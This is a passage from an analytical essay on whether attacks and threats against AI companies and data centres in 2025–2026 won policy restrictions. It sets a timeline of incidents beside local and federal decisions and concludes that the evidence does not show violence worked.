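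Another common reply is that successful terrorists are later called liberators or founding fathers, so the record contains only the failures. This biases memory and official lists of terrorists, but it does not explain Chenoweth and Stephan's results. Their data include armed movements regardless of what people later called them, and violent campaigns still did worse than nonviolent ones. One commenter cites the Weather Underground, an American group that bombed government buildings in the 1970s and some of whose members later became academics. Their careers show that society forgave them, but the group did not achieve the revolution it wanted.

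### How closely AI matches the past cases

Several features of AI make violence less likely to win restrictions than it was in the historical cases:

- **Lone attackers cannot bargain.** The people accused so far have no organisation that could credibly promise to stop, so a government would gain nothing by conceding to them.
- **A treaty needs several governments.** An attack in California puts no pressure on Beijing, and any major power could make an agreement useless by refusing to join. The stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire needed only their own employers to give way.
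- **The companies are rich.** They can pay for repairs and guards even more easily than the large abortion clinics that stayed open after attacks.
- **Governments see AI as a matter of national power.** Britain stepped in to keep Huntingdon Life Sciences going, and it had much less at stake in animal testing than the United States thinks it has in AI.

Local disputes over data centres are a closer match to the cases where violence won something, because a councillor or a small developer has no security team and can end the danger by changing one decision. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe local officials being threatened as opposition to data centres spreads across the country. Threats could therefore change some local decisions, and this would be hard to detect. Even here, violence seems unnecessary, because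 voters can remove a councillor, as they did in the town near St. Louis.

Another difference is that most Americans already have doubts about AI, so campaigners have less to gain from a shocking attack and more to lose from being associated with one. In Barcelona, the riots reduced support for the 15M movement most among people who sympathized with it only weakly, and a campaign for AI limits has many supporters of that kind. Peaceful local opposition has also put far more investment at risk than any attack on the industry, according to the estimate Wilkins cites, though some of the threatened projects may still go ahead.

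Expecting superhuman AI soon affects how tempting violence is more than how well it works. Someone who expects it in three years may be tempted by violence because lobbying seems unbearably slow, but violence has seldom worked quickly either. ETA attacked the Lemóniz nuclear plant for five years before work stopped. A short deadline also leaves less time to recover from backlash.

### Attacks and policy on one timeline

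American restrictions multiplied in the months after the April attacks, which could make it look as if the attacks worked. The table puts the main events side by side. Dates are in 2026 unless otherwise noted.

| Date | Attack or threat | Policy decision | Reason or aim that officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Threat against OpenAI's offices; arson near Paris | | |
| 6 April | Shots at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis | | |
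| 10 April | Firebomb at Altman's home | | |
| June | | Federal order on testing advanced AI models | Government access before release |
| 1 July | | Indianapolis commission refuses a pause on data centres | Special zoning instead |
| 14 July | | New York pauses large new data centres | Grid, water, air quality, climate |
| 15 July | | Indianapolis commission approves another data centre | |
| 10–19 August | | Indianapolis pauses new data centres until 2028 | Utilities, water |
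| September | Attack on Mila in Montreal | Gary, Indiana, pauses new data centres for a year | Long-term effects unknown |
| November | Damage at a Microsoft site in Amsterdam | | |
| December | | Stricter New York bill on its way to the governor | |

Indianapolis is the best place to look for an effect, because it had both an attack and a restriction. Residents had been protesting at the city's planning hearings since at least February. After the shooting, Axios reported, Gibson stood by the data centre surrounded by fellow councillors. At a packed meeting on 1 July, 86 days after the shooting, the city's Metropolitan Development Commission rejected calls for a pause and moved ahead with a special zoning district for data centres, according to WIBC's *Indy Rejects Data Center Moratorium, Moves Zoning Plan Forward* (2026).

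Nine days later the council president, Maggie Lewis, announced that she would seek a pause, after months of protests at city meetings (Anderson 2026, *Indianapolis council president to ask for data center moratorium*). The commission still voted 6–1 on 15 July to approve a scaled-back data centre on the east side, which dozens of people had come to oppose (Anderson 2026, *East side data center wins approval, despite community opposition*).

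The council passed the pause by 23 votes to 1 on 10 August. Lewis wanted time to study the effects on utilities and water (McDaniel, 2026, *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote*). The one opponent preferred clear standards to a ban. Three data centres the city had already approved could go ahead. The commission gave the pause final approval on 19 August (Cassel, 2026, *New data centers temporarily banned in Marion County*).

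Another councillor cast the only vote against the pause, so Gibson did not vote against it. Fear could explain that, but a councillor can support one project and still want a pause on new ones. The commission's two votes in July fit poorly with the idea that the shooting had frightened the city into a ban.

Other places adopted restrictions without a known attack. New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the country's first statewide pause, which covers data center projects that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). In Gary, residents packed a council forum months before the mayor, Eddie Melton, ordered a pause. Melton said he did not want a permanent decision before the city understood the consequences (Davis, *Residents' opposition leads to pause on new data centers*, 2026). By early August,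 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) reports that more than 500 local governments have restrictions, but a gadget news site is a weak source for that number.

The officials quoted on these pauses cited electricity, water and uncertainty, and they acted after pressure from residents. None mentioned violence. Officials in Emporia, Kansas, did cite threats, but as a reason to end public comment, which restricted a data centre's opponents rather than the data centre.

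State legislatures had also begun to change course before April. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026), who tracks bills for an environmental justice group, counted almost 400 new data center bills in statehouses and Congress over twelve months. Only 11% of the bills in the 2026 legislatures, some of which had opened at the start of 2025, offered new or larger incentives to developers, compared with 32% in the earlier count. With more than one new bill a day, almost any attack in that period would have been followed soon by a new proposed restriction.

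Most of the bills did not become law. In June, *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found that state restrictions were struggling to pass while towns were succeeding. Maine's legislature approved a statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it. New York's order made the industry worry that other Democrats would follow, according to *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026). By September, some governments were acting before developers had proposed anything, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that in December, lawmakers who thought the state's pause was too weak were sending the governor a stricter bill, which many residents and environmental groups wanted her to sign.

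At the federal level, a June order set up a voluntary system for the government to see leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. For those 19 days this was a binding limit on AI, and closer to what people who fear extinction want than any pause on data centres. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, so their use suggests the government was worried about what the models could do, rather than about attacks on the companies. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence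 Force'...* (October 2026). Security officials can therefore gain influence over AI without any violence by its opponents.

The timeline also cannot show that the attacks did no harm. If they made some legislators unwilling to stand beside campaigners, the number of restrictions could still have risen because voters were so unhappy about data centres, but by less than it would have without the attacks. The dates alone are not enough to blame the attacks for Maine's veto and the July refusal in Indianapolis, or to credit them with the later pauses.
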